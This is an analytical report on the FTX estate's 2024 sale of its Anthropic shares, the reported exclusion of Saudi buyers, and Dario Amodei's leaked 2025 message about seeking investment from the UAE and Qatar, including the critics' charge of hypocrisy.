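# Reports that Anthropic excluded Saudi buyers from the sale of FTX's stake

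## How FTX's Anthropic shares came to be sold, and who bought them

In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money while bankers sought buyers for FTX's large stake in the company. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. People still cite the report because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked July 2025 message that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and state funds from both countries have since invested.

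The shares belonged to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. New managers, supervised by a court, were selling FTX's assets to repay its customers and other creditors. Lawyers and reporters call the bankrupt group of companies the FTX estate.

### How FTX came to own the shares

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, put $500 million into Anthropic. Bloomberg saw the figure in an internal document from before the bankruptcy, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Pauses Sale of $500M Stake in AI Firm Anthropic* (2023). Most press accounts date the purchase to 2021, but Anthropic did not announce the funding round until April 2022.

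Court papers reconcile the dates. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), under which the estate later sold most of the shares, includes a schedule of the documents governing FTX's holding. The oldest is a purchase agreement of 5 October 2021, which the parties amended in March and April 2022. It covered an "M-SAFE", apparently a variant of the SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays at once and receives shares later, usually when the company next prices its shares in a funding round. So FTX seems to have committed its money in October 2021 and received its shares through the April 2022 round.

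That round was Anthropic's Series B, which Anthropic put at $580 million. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, then FTX's chief executive, as the lead investor. If all of FTX's $500 million counted towards the round, FTX and Alameda supplied about 86% of it. The other participants included Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive. An Alameda company, Alameda Research Ventures (now Clifton Bay Investments), legally owned the shares.

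This was a primary investment, meaning FTX bought new shares directly from Anthropic, which received the money. Anthropic received no money from later sales of those shares.

CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* described FTX's shares as class B shares with no voting rights. The sale contract covers "Series B Preferred Stock" and has no clause on how many votes the shares carry. Both labels can fit the same shares, since a series usually refers to a funding round and a class to a set of rights. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation would show whether the shares carry votes, but the estate did not attach it to the contract.

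The owner of non-voting shares gains or loses with the company's value but cannot vote on its directors or on a merger. Buyers of FTX's shares may still have had access to company information, because each had to join Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, and agreements of that type commonly entitle larger shareholders to financial information. The filing does not include the terms of Anthropic's agreement.

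### From bankruptcy to court approval

FTX's companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 and 14 November 2022, under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code. In a Chapter 11 case, managers keep control of the assets while they work out, under court supervision, how to pay the creditors. FTX's customers wanted their money back, and shares in a private company are hard to divide among many claimants and hard for them to resell. Early in 2024 the estate also dropped its plans to restart the exchange, so it had no use for a long-term holding in an AI company.

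By then the estate had already tried to sell the stake once. Perella Weinberg Partners, the investment bank advising the estate, told bidders in June 2023 that it was pausing the sale, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023). Potential buyers had already spent several months studying private information about the stake. Earlier that month, the news site Semafor had reported that the estate hoped to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. The delay proved profitable, as the same shares had brought in more than $1.3 billion a year later.

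The estate tried again in early February 2024, this time by asking the bankruptcy court for permission. In its motion, the estate said it held 7.84% of Anthropic and proposed to sell the shares by auction or in private deals, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. Its lawyers blacked out the price they had in mind because, they argued, publishing it could weaken the bids. At Anthropic's last reported valuation, up to $18 billion in December 2023, the stake was worth about $1.4 billion.

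A company in Chapter 11 normally needs the court's approval, with a notice period, for each large sale. The estate instead asked for one set of procedures to cover all sales of the Anthropic shares, because the prices of young AI companies moved quickly and it did not want to miss a good time to sell. It proposed to sell in portions, at times that followed Anthropic's "capital raising efforts", according to the motion quoted in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. This timing presumably suited Anthropic too, since a shareholder who sells old shares while the company is selling new ones competes with it for investors. The estate also told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale.

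Judge John Dorsey heard and approved the motion on 22 February, and the court entered the written order on 29 February. David Adler, speaking for a group of creditors, had objected that the sale might harm their rights, and the two sides had settled the matter by adding language to the order, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Some creditors argued that FTX had bought the shares with customers' deposits, so the shares should go to customers. The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, answered that the estate was treating the shares like any other asset, "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

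### What the contract let Anthropic do

The estate signed its contract with the buyers on 22 March 2024, the day CNBC published its report. Every buyer agreed to pay $30.0045 a share. The court still had to approve the deal, and the estate could keep looking for better offers until then. A new bidder who offered more per share could take shares from the existing buyers, who could raise their own price to keep them. Creditors had until 1 April to object, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

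CNBC reported that Anthropic kept out a group of buyers, although it did not own the shares. The contract gave Anthropic a possible way to do so. The transfer papers for each buyer were to include a "Subject Company Consent", in which Anthropic consented to the transfer and to the buyer's admission as a shareholder, and an agreement between the estate, the buyer and Anthropic.

The sale left in place any power Anthropic already had to restrict transfers of its shares. Courts often let a bankrupt estate sell assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, but here the court's order and the contract both made an exception for "permitted encumbrances", which under the contract include any transfer restrictions in Anthropic's governing documents.

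It is harder to establish how strong that hold was. The contract does not list grounds on which Anthropic could withhold its consent. The governing documents include a "Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement" of 30 January 2024, but the estate did not file its terms with the contract. A right of first refusal lets its holder buy shares before an outsider can, on the terms the outsider has offered. The agreement's title does not establish that Anthropic could have bought FTX's shares itself, because in many start-ups these agreements apply to the founders' shares but not to those of outside investors.

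No clause in the contract bars buyers from Saudi Arabia or any other country. Completion did not depend on a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for national-security risk, and each buyer warranted that it needed no official approval other than the court's order. If Anthropic did turn Saudi buyers away, it must have done so outside the contract, most likely while the bankers were drawing up the list.

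### The buyers

The contract's schedule of buyers has 24 entries. The amounts below are the number of shares multiplied by the price.

| Buyer, March 2024 | Shares | Amount | Portion of the March batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 57% |
| Jane Street Global Trading | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11% |
| Funds under Fidelity's management | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5% |
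| HOF Capital AF Growth | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3% |
| 20 other buyers | 6,969,266 | $209.1 million | 24% |
| Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million | 100% |

Jane Street is the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked before founding FTX. The smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation, which spent about $5 million, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which spent about $1 million, and a private individual who spent about $20 million. Several entries in the schedule are vehicles that pool other people's money, including two each from Forge and Hiive, which run marketplaces for shares in private companies. The schedule lists these vehicles but not their investors, so it doesn't by itself show where all the money came from.

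CoinDesk (2024) reported that ATIC, the largest buyer, is wholly owned by Mubadala. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, and in 2024 it also became a founding partner of MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI. A Gulf government was thus the main buyer in a sale from which Anthropic had reportedly excluded Saudi Arabia. ATIC paid $500 million, as much as FTX had paid for its entire stake less than three years earlier.

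The estate disclosed the sale of its remaining shares in a court filing of 31 May 2024. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* gave the price as $452.2 million, still subject to Judge Dorsey's approval. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reported that the sale covered about 15 million shares, again at roughly $30 each, and that the largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, took 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. BeInCrypto gave 4.5 million as the size of the whole batch, which cannot be right, since that many shares would have cost only $135 million at $30 each.

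ATIC bought about 57% of the March batch, but its 16.7 million shares were only about 37% of the roughly 44.5 million sold in the two batches. The common statement that Abu Dhabi took most of FTX's stake is therefore wrong. The 37% figure assumes ATIC bought nothing in May, but even if it had bought as many shares then as G Squared did, it would have ended with less than half. ATIC's part of FTX's 7.84% stake comes to about 2.9% of Anthropic, or somewhat less if Anthropic had issued new shares since the estate calculated its percentage.

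At $30 a share, the buyers paid close to the going rate. If 44.5 million shares made up 7.84% of Anthropic, that price valued the company at about $17 billion. CryptoSlate reported that the sale was based on a valuation of $18.4 billion. New shares issued in the meantime could explain the difference, as could a small discount for non-voting shares.

### Where the money went

Both batches were secondary sales, in which one shareholder sells existing shares to another, so none of the money, including ATIC's, went to Anthropic. The roughly $1.34 billion went to the FTX estate to repay customers and other creditors. The estate gained about $836 million on the original $500 million investment. The Block quoted Dietderich as telling the court that proceeds from all the estate's assets were going into "blended unsegregated accounts".

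Anthropic gave up no money by refusing a buyer for FTX's shares, as it would have by turning down an investor in newly issued shares. This affects how much can be inferred from the reported exclusion. If anyone lost money, it was FTX's creditors, because fewer bidders would have competed for the stake. There is no public record of what a Saudi buyer would have offered.

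## What the March 2024 report said about Saudi buyers

All the evidence that Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024 comes from one CNBC story published on 22 March. Other outlets, including Reuters, repeated it within days, but they credited CNBC and seem to have added no sources of their own.

### The claims and their sources

The account below draws on three articles. The Block (2024) quotes the central passage of CNBC's story word for word, PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* gives the fullest summary, and an article on CryptoRank (2024) adds a detail about the sourcing.

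| CNBC's claim | Who told CNBC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had ruled out taking Saudi money | "People familiar with the matter" |
| Anthropic's executives cited national security | One of those people |
| The founders told the bankers about Saudi Arabia, and would not object to other sovereign wealth funds | Unnamed sources |
| The founders could challenge potential investors but had no part in the fundraising or the talks | Probably the same sources, though PYMNTS does not attribute it separately |
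| Mubadala was actively considering a purchase | One source, according to CryptoRank |
| The sale would close within about two weeks | Unnamed sources with knowledge of the talks |

CNBC's claim about Mubadala held up. Clifton Bay Investments, the FTX company that owned the shares, signed its contract with the buyers on the day CNBC published its report, and Mubadala's subsidiary ATIC took more than half of that batch of shares. CNBC's sources evidently knew the deal well, which makes their claim about Saudi Arabia more credible. They described Mubadala as still considering a purchase that its subsidiary signed for the same day, so they were either cautious or slightly out of date.

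The national-security reason is less well supported than the exclusion itself. Several people told CNBC that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, but only one gave the reason, and that person was relaying what executives had said. The executives may have had other reasons too, and national security is an easy one to give to a banker. A source at Anthropic might have wanted the company to look principled, while a banker or a rival bidder would have had less reason to care. CNBC's descriptions don't make clear which of these its sources were.

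### How the founders could refuse a buyer

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, reportedly took no part in the talks with investors, but they told the bankers whose money they would not accept. These accounts can both be true if the founders set that condition early on and left the bankers to find buyers who met it.

Outlets also described the founders' power differently. PYMNTS and CryptoRank said the founders could "challenge" potential investors, The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* said they could reject them, and CryptoSlate said they could vet them. A right to reject is a veto, but a right to challenge might only let the founders object and leave the decision to someone else, such as the estate or the judge. PYMNTS and CryptoRank use such similar wording that both probably took it from CNBC, so "challenge" is the safer reading.

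The sale contract provided for Anthropic's consent to each transfer, and the company's two most senior executives could presumably have told it to withhold that consent. They may not have needed to, because the estate's bankers had good reason not to bring forward a buyer the company disliked. The estate wanted a quick sale and had told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic. An objection made by phone would have been enough, and it would not have appeared in the court file.

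### What remains unknown

None of the accounts names a Saudi fund or reports that one made an offer. Anthropic may have turned down a bid, or it may have told the bankers in advance not to look for one. PYMNTS noted that Saudi Arabia was planning to invest $40 billion in AI and its Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund with more than $900 billion, was discussing the plan with venture capital firms. PYMNTS did not report that PIF wanted FTX's Anthropic shares, though the plan makes PIF the obvious candidate.

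The scope of the refusal is also unclear. It might have covered only the Saudi state, or private Saudi investors too. It might not have applied to Saudi money in the pooled vehicles that bought some of the shares. CNBC's phrase "taking money from the Saudis" could even describe a general policy that also covered new shares. But the sources were discussing the FTX sale, and a policy on future funding rounds would need separate evidence.

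Anthropic appears never to have confirmed or denied the decision in public. Amodei had a chance to discuss it about six weeks later, when the interviewer for TIME's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024) asked where Anthropic would find the money for its later models. He answered that it was hard to say, and mentioned traditional investors, large providers of computing power and "miscellaneous other sources that we may not have thought of". The published text, which TIME condensed, does not mention Saudi Arabia. In June 2026 Anthropic declined to comment for The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), but that article was about Anthropic's Emirati investors, not the 2024 sale.

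### Whether a Saudi shareholder would have been a security risk

CFIUS, a committee of federal departments and agencies chaired by the Treasury, judges such risks for the US government. It reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses and can demand changes to a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it.

Since a 2018 law, CFIUS can also review some purchases that fall well short of control. These are investments in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Even then, the investment must give the foreign buyer at least one of the following:

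- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer to it
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data
- access to technical information that the company keeps private (ordinary financial information doesn't count)

FTX's shares reportedly had no voting rights. A buyer who received only those shares and the usual financial reports would probably have been outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. CryptoSlate suggested that CFIUS might intervene because state-backed funds were interested, but it did not report that the committee had done so, and the parties did not make the sale conditional on a review. So if Anthropic refused Saudi money for security reasons, it was probably applying a stricter standard than the law required.

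A company can reasonably do that, since a small shareholder can cause trouble that CFIUS has no power to review. For example, a state-owned fund could pass the information it receives as a shareholder to its government. This risk looks small as long as Anthropic gave shareholders only ordinary financial reports, which would not contain what a foreign government would most want from an AI company, such as its training methods or the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy).

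Influence through the promise of future money is a more serious concern, and it doesn't depend on votes. A fund with hundreds of billions of dollars can hint that it will invest more in the next round, and a company that hopes for the money will hesitate to offend the fund's government. Anthropic was exposed to this pressure. It had raised around $7 billion by May 2024, according to TIME, and Amodei expected to need more. The Intercept reported that in his 2025 message, Amodei conceded that Gulf investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. But a fund can make such promises without owning any shares, so keeping Saudi Arabia out of the FTX sale would have reduced this risk only a little.

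US officials also feared that Gulf states with close ties to Beijing would let American AI technology reach China. They were mostly worried about advanced chips and the data centres that use them. A non-voting stake would be a poor way to obtain either, but it could lead to a closer partnership in which the shareholder asked for more.

Amodei's remarks to TIME fit a security motive. He thought people might come to regard the most powerful models as "national-security-critical", and he wanted democratic governments to lead in the technology. Someone with those views could well object to a Saudi state fund, but would have the same reason to object to a fund owned by Abu Dhabi.

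### The case for separating Saudi Arabia from the UAE

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both wealthy monarchies without free elections, and both did extensive business with China. Any security reason for accepting one and refusing the other would have to be more specific than that.

The best candidate for an explanation is how the US government had treated investors from the two countries. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that, after a CFIUS review, the government had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in the small American AI chip designer Rain AI. Mubadala, by contrast, was the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the US military, and CFIUS had cleared GlobalFoundries' purchase of IBM's chip business in 2015. An executive who looked at those two cases in March 2024 could reasonably have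 concluded that Washington was comfortable with Mubadala and wary of Saudi money in AI.

In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors had accused him of taking payments for private information about users who criticised the Saudi government. The case is directly relevant to whether a technology company should trust the Saudi government, although the spying relied on employees, not a shareholding.

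A sale to PIF would also have tied Anthropic by name to the fund's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. US intelligence agencies concluded, in an assessment released in 2021, that he had approved the operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. That association is a strong reason to refuse, but it concerns ethics and reputation more than AI security.

### The case against

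At the time, Washington was worried about what the UAE's links to China meant for AI. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials feared G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, could pass advanced American technology to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company denied wrongdoing and said it was cutting its Chinese ties. Mubadala was a separate company, but it owned part of G42, and the two were founding partners in MGX.

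US export rules did not distinguish between Saudi Arabia and the UAE either. From October 2023, American companies needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to either country.

The UAE also had a record of digital spying, which The Intercept described in 2026 when it criticised Anthropic's later Emirati investors. Much of that record involves Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs both G42 and MGX. In a 2020 investigation, Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab placed the sheikh at the centre of numerous hacking and surveillance operations. Marczak also connected him, through G42, to ToTok, a messaging app that the UAE government used to spy on people, according to a 2019 New York Times report. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE was, like China, "at the forefront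 of AI-based authoritarian surveillance".

Human-rights ratings only slightly support distinguishing Saudi Arabia from the UAE. The Intercept cited the UAE's score of 18 out of 100 on an index of political rights and civil liberties published by Freedom House, an American organisation. Saudi Arabia scored 8 in the 2024 edition. Freedom House classed both countries as "not free".

Some of The Intercept's evidence is only indirectly relevant to the 2024 sale because it concerns G42 and MGX. The buyer of FTX's shares belonged to Mubadala, which Sheikh Tahnoun does not chair. An American company could also argue that the US government had decided to work with Abu Dhabi to draw it away from China. In April 2024, a few weeks after the CNBC story, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with US government support, and G42 agreed to security conditions.

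But these points only support the narrow claim that Mubadala was an investor the US government knew and had previously approved. They don't support a broader principle that AI companies should refuse authoritarian governments as owners, because Abu Dhabi's government owns Mubadala just as the Saudi government owns PIF. The narrow claim is a respectable reason for Anthropic's reported choice, but no source has reported that it was Anthropic's reason.

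The founders may also have had a practical reason to exclude only the Saudis. Mubadala's ATIC put up $500 million of the $884 million that the estate raised in March, and the estate owed its creditors the best price it could get. Turning away a Saudi fund that may never have bid would have cost the estate little. If Anthropic had tried to turn away Mubadala as well, the estate would have had a strong incentive to resist, and the founders might not have prevailed. Perhaps they objected only to the investor they minded most. This is speculation, but it fits the reported facts as well as the security explanation does.

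### How other outlets changed the story

The most common mistake in 2024 was to present Anthropic as the seller. The Block wrote that Anthropic was looking for a buyer for FTX's stake and was considering selling it to other sovereign wealth funds. Reuters wrote that Anthropic was "weighing a slate of sovereign wealth funds", and The Decoder wrote in a headline that it was seeking new investors. CNBC may have started this, because the web address of its story describes Anthropic as lining up a new slate of investors. The mistake makes it look as if Anthropic gave up funding on principle when it refused Saudi buyers, and as if it chose Mubadala, when CNBC's sources said only that the founders didn't object to Mubadala.

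FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX's Anthropic stake sale* (2024) wrongly includes UAE investors in its headline. The article itself reports the exclusion of Saudi investors only and names Mubadala as a potential backer. It appeared on the day an Abu Dhabi company agreed to buy more shares than any other buyer. It also wrongly places the bankruptcy court, which was in Delaware, in New York.

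CryptoSlate named the right countries but added to the reasons. It wrote that Anthropic's decision "reportedly" stemmed from national security and "geopolitical complexities", such as Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human-rights record, including Khashoggi's killing. The CNBC passage quoted by The Block gives only national security as the reason, as do PYMNTS and The Decoder. CryptoSlate may have presented background about the kingdom as Anthropic's motives. The founders may well have had Khashoggi in mind, but none of CNBC's sources is known to have said so.

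CryptoRank's version made the evidence sound firmer than it was. It said Anthropic had "explicitly stated" its refusal, but the founders had reportedly told only the bankers, and the public knew of it only through unnamed sources.

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic "initially ruled out taking the region's money on national security and moral grounds" and then backtracked. Semafor gave no source for this. If it was referring to the 2024 sale, it turned a refusal of Saudi money into a refusal of all Gulf money and added a moral reason that CNBC's source is not known to have given. If Anthropic had refused only Saudi money, it would not have broken that rule by later taking money from Abu Dhabi or Qatar.

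## Amodei's July 2025 message on Gulf investment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message on 20 July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published extracts. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) gives the date of the message. Other outlets quoted the extracts at length within days, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have disputed them. Amodei explained the 2025 decision in his own words, whereas reports of the 2024 exclusion rely on unnamed sources.

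### What Amodei proposed

The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic would pursue a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries". Amodei seems to have meant that investors would get only shares in return for their money. Kurko (2025) reported in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that he wanted to keep them from gaining "leverage" over the company.

Amodei estimated that "easily $100B or more" of capital was available in the Middle East. Without access to it, he wrote, Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay among the developers of the most capable models. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, so he can hardly have expected to raise the full $100 billion soon. He thought the company could get many billions without accepting conditions.

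Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. These governments would gain through their state funds as Anthropic's shares rose in value. He called this "a real downside", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

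Amodei distinguished between accepting investment and supplying hardware. According to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, he argued that handing authoritarian governments the key equipment for AI was "dangerous" because they could use the technology to dominate militarily or to put pressure on democracies. Anthropic would therefore not build data centres in the region. The distinction makes sense because a government can seize a data centre on its own territory and run AI models on the chips inside, but owning shares doesn't give it the hardware to train or run them.

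Amodei was happy to sell Anthropic's products in the Gulf. He called that a "pure positive" as long as the company built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. In June 2026 The Intercept found signs in public internet records that G42 and MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI companies, had set up access to Anthropic's tools for their staff. The records don't show how the staff used them. Enforcing the policy at G42 would be difficult, though. An engineer who had worked there told WIRED that AI had analysed every conversation on ToTok, the messaging app the UAE used for spying, to find what the government considered suspicious.

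### The argument and its weak points

Put in order, the points in the published extracts make roughly this argument:

1. Anthropic should stay among the developers of the most capable models.
2. Staying there takes enormous amounts of capital, and the Gulf has a great deal of it.
3. Rivals already deal with Gulf governments on a larger scale, so Anthropic would fall behind by abstaining and would not stop them.
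4. A purely financial stake gives an investor little control over the company.
5. Enriching dictators is a real cost, but a smaller one than falling behind.

The conclusion is that Anthropic should take Gulf money while refusing to build there.

Amodei assumed the first premise, which many critics of AI companies would reject. Anthropic usually argues that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and that a safety-minded company at the frontier can influence the others. Someone who thinks another well-funded competitor only speeds up the race has no reason to want Anthropic to raise the money, from the Gulf or anywhere else.

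On the second premise, Amodei was right about the scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But it also reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, more than Amodei's lower estimate for the entire Gulf. Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed Gulf money to stay at the frontier, at least up to October 2026. Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 how easily the company would raise money from other investors, though, and its commitments are about six times its cash. His claim that Gulf capital would be a large benefit holds up better than any claim that Anthropic couldn't do without it.

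Good evidence supports the third premise. The technology executives who accompanied President Trump on his Gulf tour in May 2025 included Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, but nobody from Anthropic, as Kurko noted. An Emirati state-owned investor was backing Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, and the Saudi government's AI company, Humain, was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting ever closer to the region's governments. He thought other AI companies typically believed that "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine", as Oladimeji quoted him. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

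Those rivals were getting electricity and building sites as well as money. Anthropic had ruled out seeking electricity or sites, and Amodei presented taking only investment as a way to reduce the resulting disadvantage while "remaining less objectionable".

The fourth premise is the one Amodei himself doubted. The part about formal control is easy to establish. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. A Gulf fund could not outvote the founders' company and the trust, however many shares it bought.

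Amodei was more worried about the money that investors hadn't yet invested. He wrote that the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them "some soft power" and make their requests harder to resist. He also feared that Anthropic might not get the largest sums unless it agreed to some of what they wanted. He proposed to see how much the company could raise without agreeing, and "then hold firm if they ask".

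This is a rather weak statement of intent. Investors tend to make demands when a company badly needs their money, which is when refusing is hardest. Anthropic could have committed itself in advance, for instance by limiting how much of any funding round Gulf states could buy, or by publicly promising not to build data centres there. The published extracts contain no such commitment. A stock-market listing should reduce the pressure, because Anthropic could then sell new shares to the public.

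Whether the fifth premise is true depends mostly on whether the second is. If Anthropic could have raised enough money elsewhere, it enriched dictators for a modest advantage. If it couldn't, Amodei's trade-off looks much more reasonable, at least to someone who accepts the first premise.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published nine months before the message, set out his hopes for what powerful AI could do for the world. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", and that democracies therefore had to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He wanted this both to stop authoritarian governments from overpowering democracies and to prevent human-rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

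The Decoder, Kurko and Oladimeji all compared the leaked message with the essay, and Oladimeji wrote that the message "chafes against" Amodei's earlier statements. Tangermann didn't mention the essay but was harsher, writing that Amodei "simply can't let his conscience win". The critics have a serious case, because Amodei had said that democracies must set the terms and was now offering two monarchies a share of the profits and, by his own admission, some influence. His second reason makes this worse, because governments can repress their own citizens without ever threatening a democracy, and the UAE has a long record of digital surveillance.

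The essay conflicts less with accepting Gulf investment than that one passage suggests. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The strategy concerns hardware and military power, and he didn't discuss who should be allowed to own shares in AI companies. Gulf money could help an American company scale up quickly, as the strategy recommends.

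But Amodei also wanted the coalition to share the benefits of AI with other countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Under the plan in his message, the UAE and Qatar would receive benefits as shareholders and do nothing for democracy in return. The investment gives away benefits that Amodei had wanted democracies to bargain with, though it doesn't break the essay's rule about hardware.

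Amodei expected to be accused of hypocrisy. He listed the accusation as a "Comms Headache", according to The Intercept, and complained of critics who were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". His better answer was that Anthropic had failed to prevent the race "at the collective level" and was now "stuck with it as an individual company", so it could want a rule that binds every company and still decline to follow it alone.

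This is right as a general principle. People can campaign for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money, and a government that proposes a disarmament treaty can keep its weapons until the others sign. The principle applies where acting alone would require a large sacrifice and achieve little, and Anthropic could plausibly argue that this was such a case. Gulf funds could invest in other AI companies. By June 2026 MGX owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, according to Semafor, so a refusal by Anthropic would probably not have kept Abu Dhabi out of the industry.

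The reply depends on Anthropic having wanted a rule that applied to everyone. Amodei had publicly argued for keeping chips from adversaries, and the race he described in the message was largely about training models in the Gulf, but nothing in the published extracts suggests that Anthropic had ever proposed a rule against Gulf shareholders. The reply would be a good defence of building data centres in the Gulf, which Anthropic still refused to do, but it is a weaker defence of accepting Gulf investment.

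Every company in the race could also give this reply. OpenAI could say that it would prefer that nobody built in the Gulf, but that its rivals leave it no choice. If each company reasons this way, the race to the bottom continues, and Anthropic's decision gives the next company one more precedent to cite. The reply doesn't answer the objection to enriching dictators either, because someone who thinks that wrong in itself won't be persuaded by hearing that others do it too. Amodei largely accepted that this was a downside, but said the benefits were larger.

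Anthropic did little to defend the decision in public. The outlets that followed up on WIRED's story carried no statement from the company. In September 2025, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

### What Amodei and his critics said later

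In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies themselves. He wrote that countries in the third group posed a "fundamentally different and lesser risk" than China because most have no company that can build frontier models. He warned that their governments might seize the data centres and use the AI running there.

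The ranking fits the line he drew in July 2025, which makes that line look less like an excuse invented for the occasion. But his list omits the influence of foreign shareholders, which he had worried about in the message. In the same essay he raised the possibility that, once powerful AI exists, autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". He offered this as a stronger version of his position but did not commit to it. Anyone who held that view would struggle to justify taking money from autocrats to build the technology.

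Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, revived the dispute. The company said it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. The Intercept pointed out that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic. Matthew Tokson, a law professor interviewed by The Intercept, agreed with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, but thought the company's talk of democracy reflected "a cynical policy position" and was meant to discourage regulation.

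The omission is awkward for Anthropic, though a paper on competition between the United States and China had an obvious reason to focus on China. Soft power gained by Gulf investors could also explain the omission, and one paper isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Tokson infers more than the evidence supports. Amodei could sincerely fear what autocrats would do with AI and still think that a small financial stake wouldn't help them do it. The investment does show that he will compromise his opposition to authoritarian governments for money, as he had more or less told his staff.

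### What changed and what did not

Tangermann called the message "a major reversal" and Kurko called it an "about-face". Both compared it with the reported refusal of Saudi money in 2024, but that comparison is wrong because Amodei named only the UAE and Qatar. Bloomberg more carefully described Gulf state money as a source that Anthropic had "previously ignored".

In 2024 Anthropic had only let an Emirati state company buy FTX's old shares, but in 2025 it sought primary investment from Gulf governments, which might then invest again in later rounds. That created the dependence Amodei was worried about. He told staff that he wished the company weren't in this position, which suggests that it had previously preferred to do without Gulf money. Anthropic gave up that preference, which it had apparently never announced as a policy, but still opposed data centres in the region.

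Some retellings exaggerated the change or confused the details. *Money doesn't stink* (Sakif K., 2025) named the two countries as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which would have made the change a true reversal of the 2024 decision. Tangermann wrote that Amodei had personally cited national security in 2024, but CNBC's source had mentioned only executives. Kurko described the FTX shares as Anthropic's stake in FTX, when they were FTX's stake in Anthropic.

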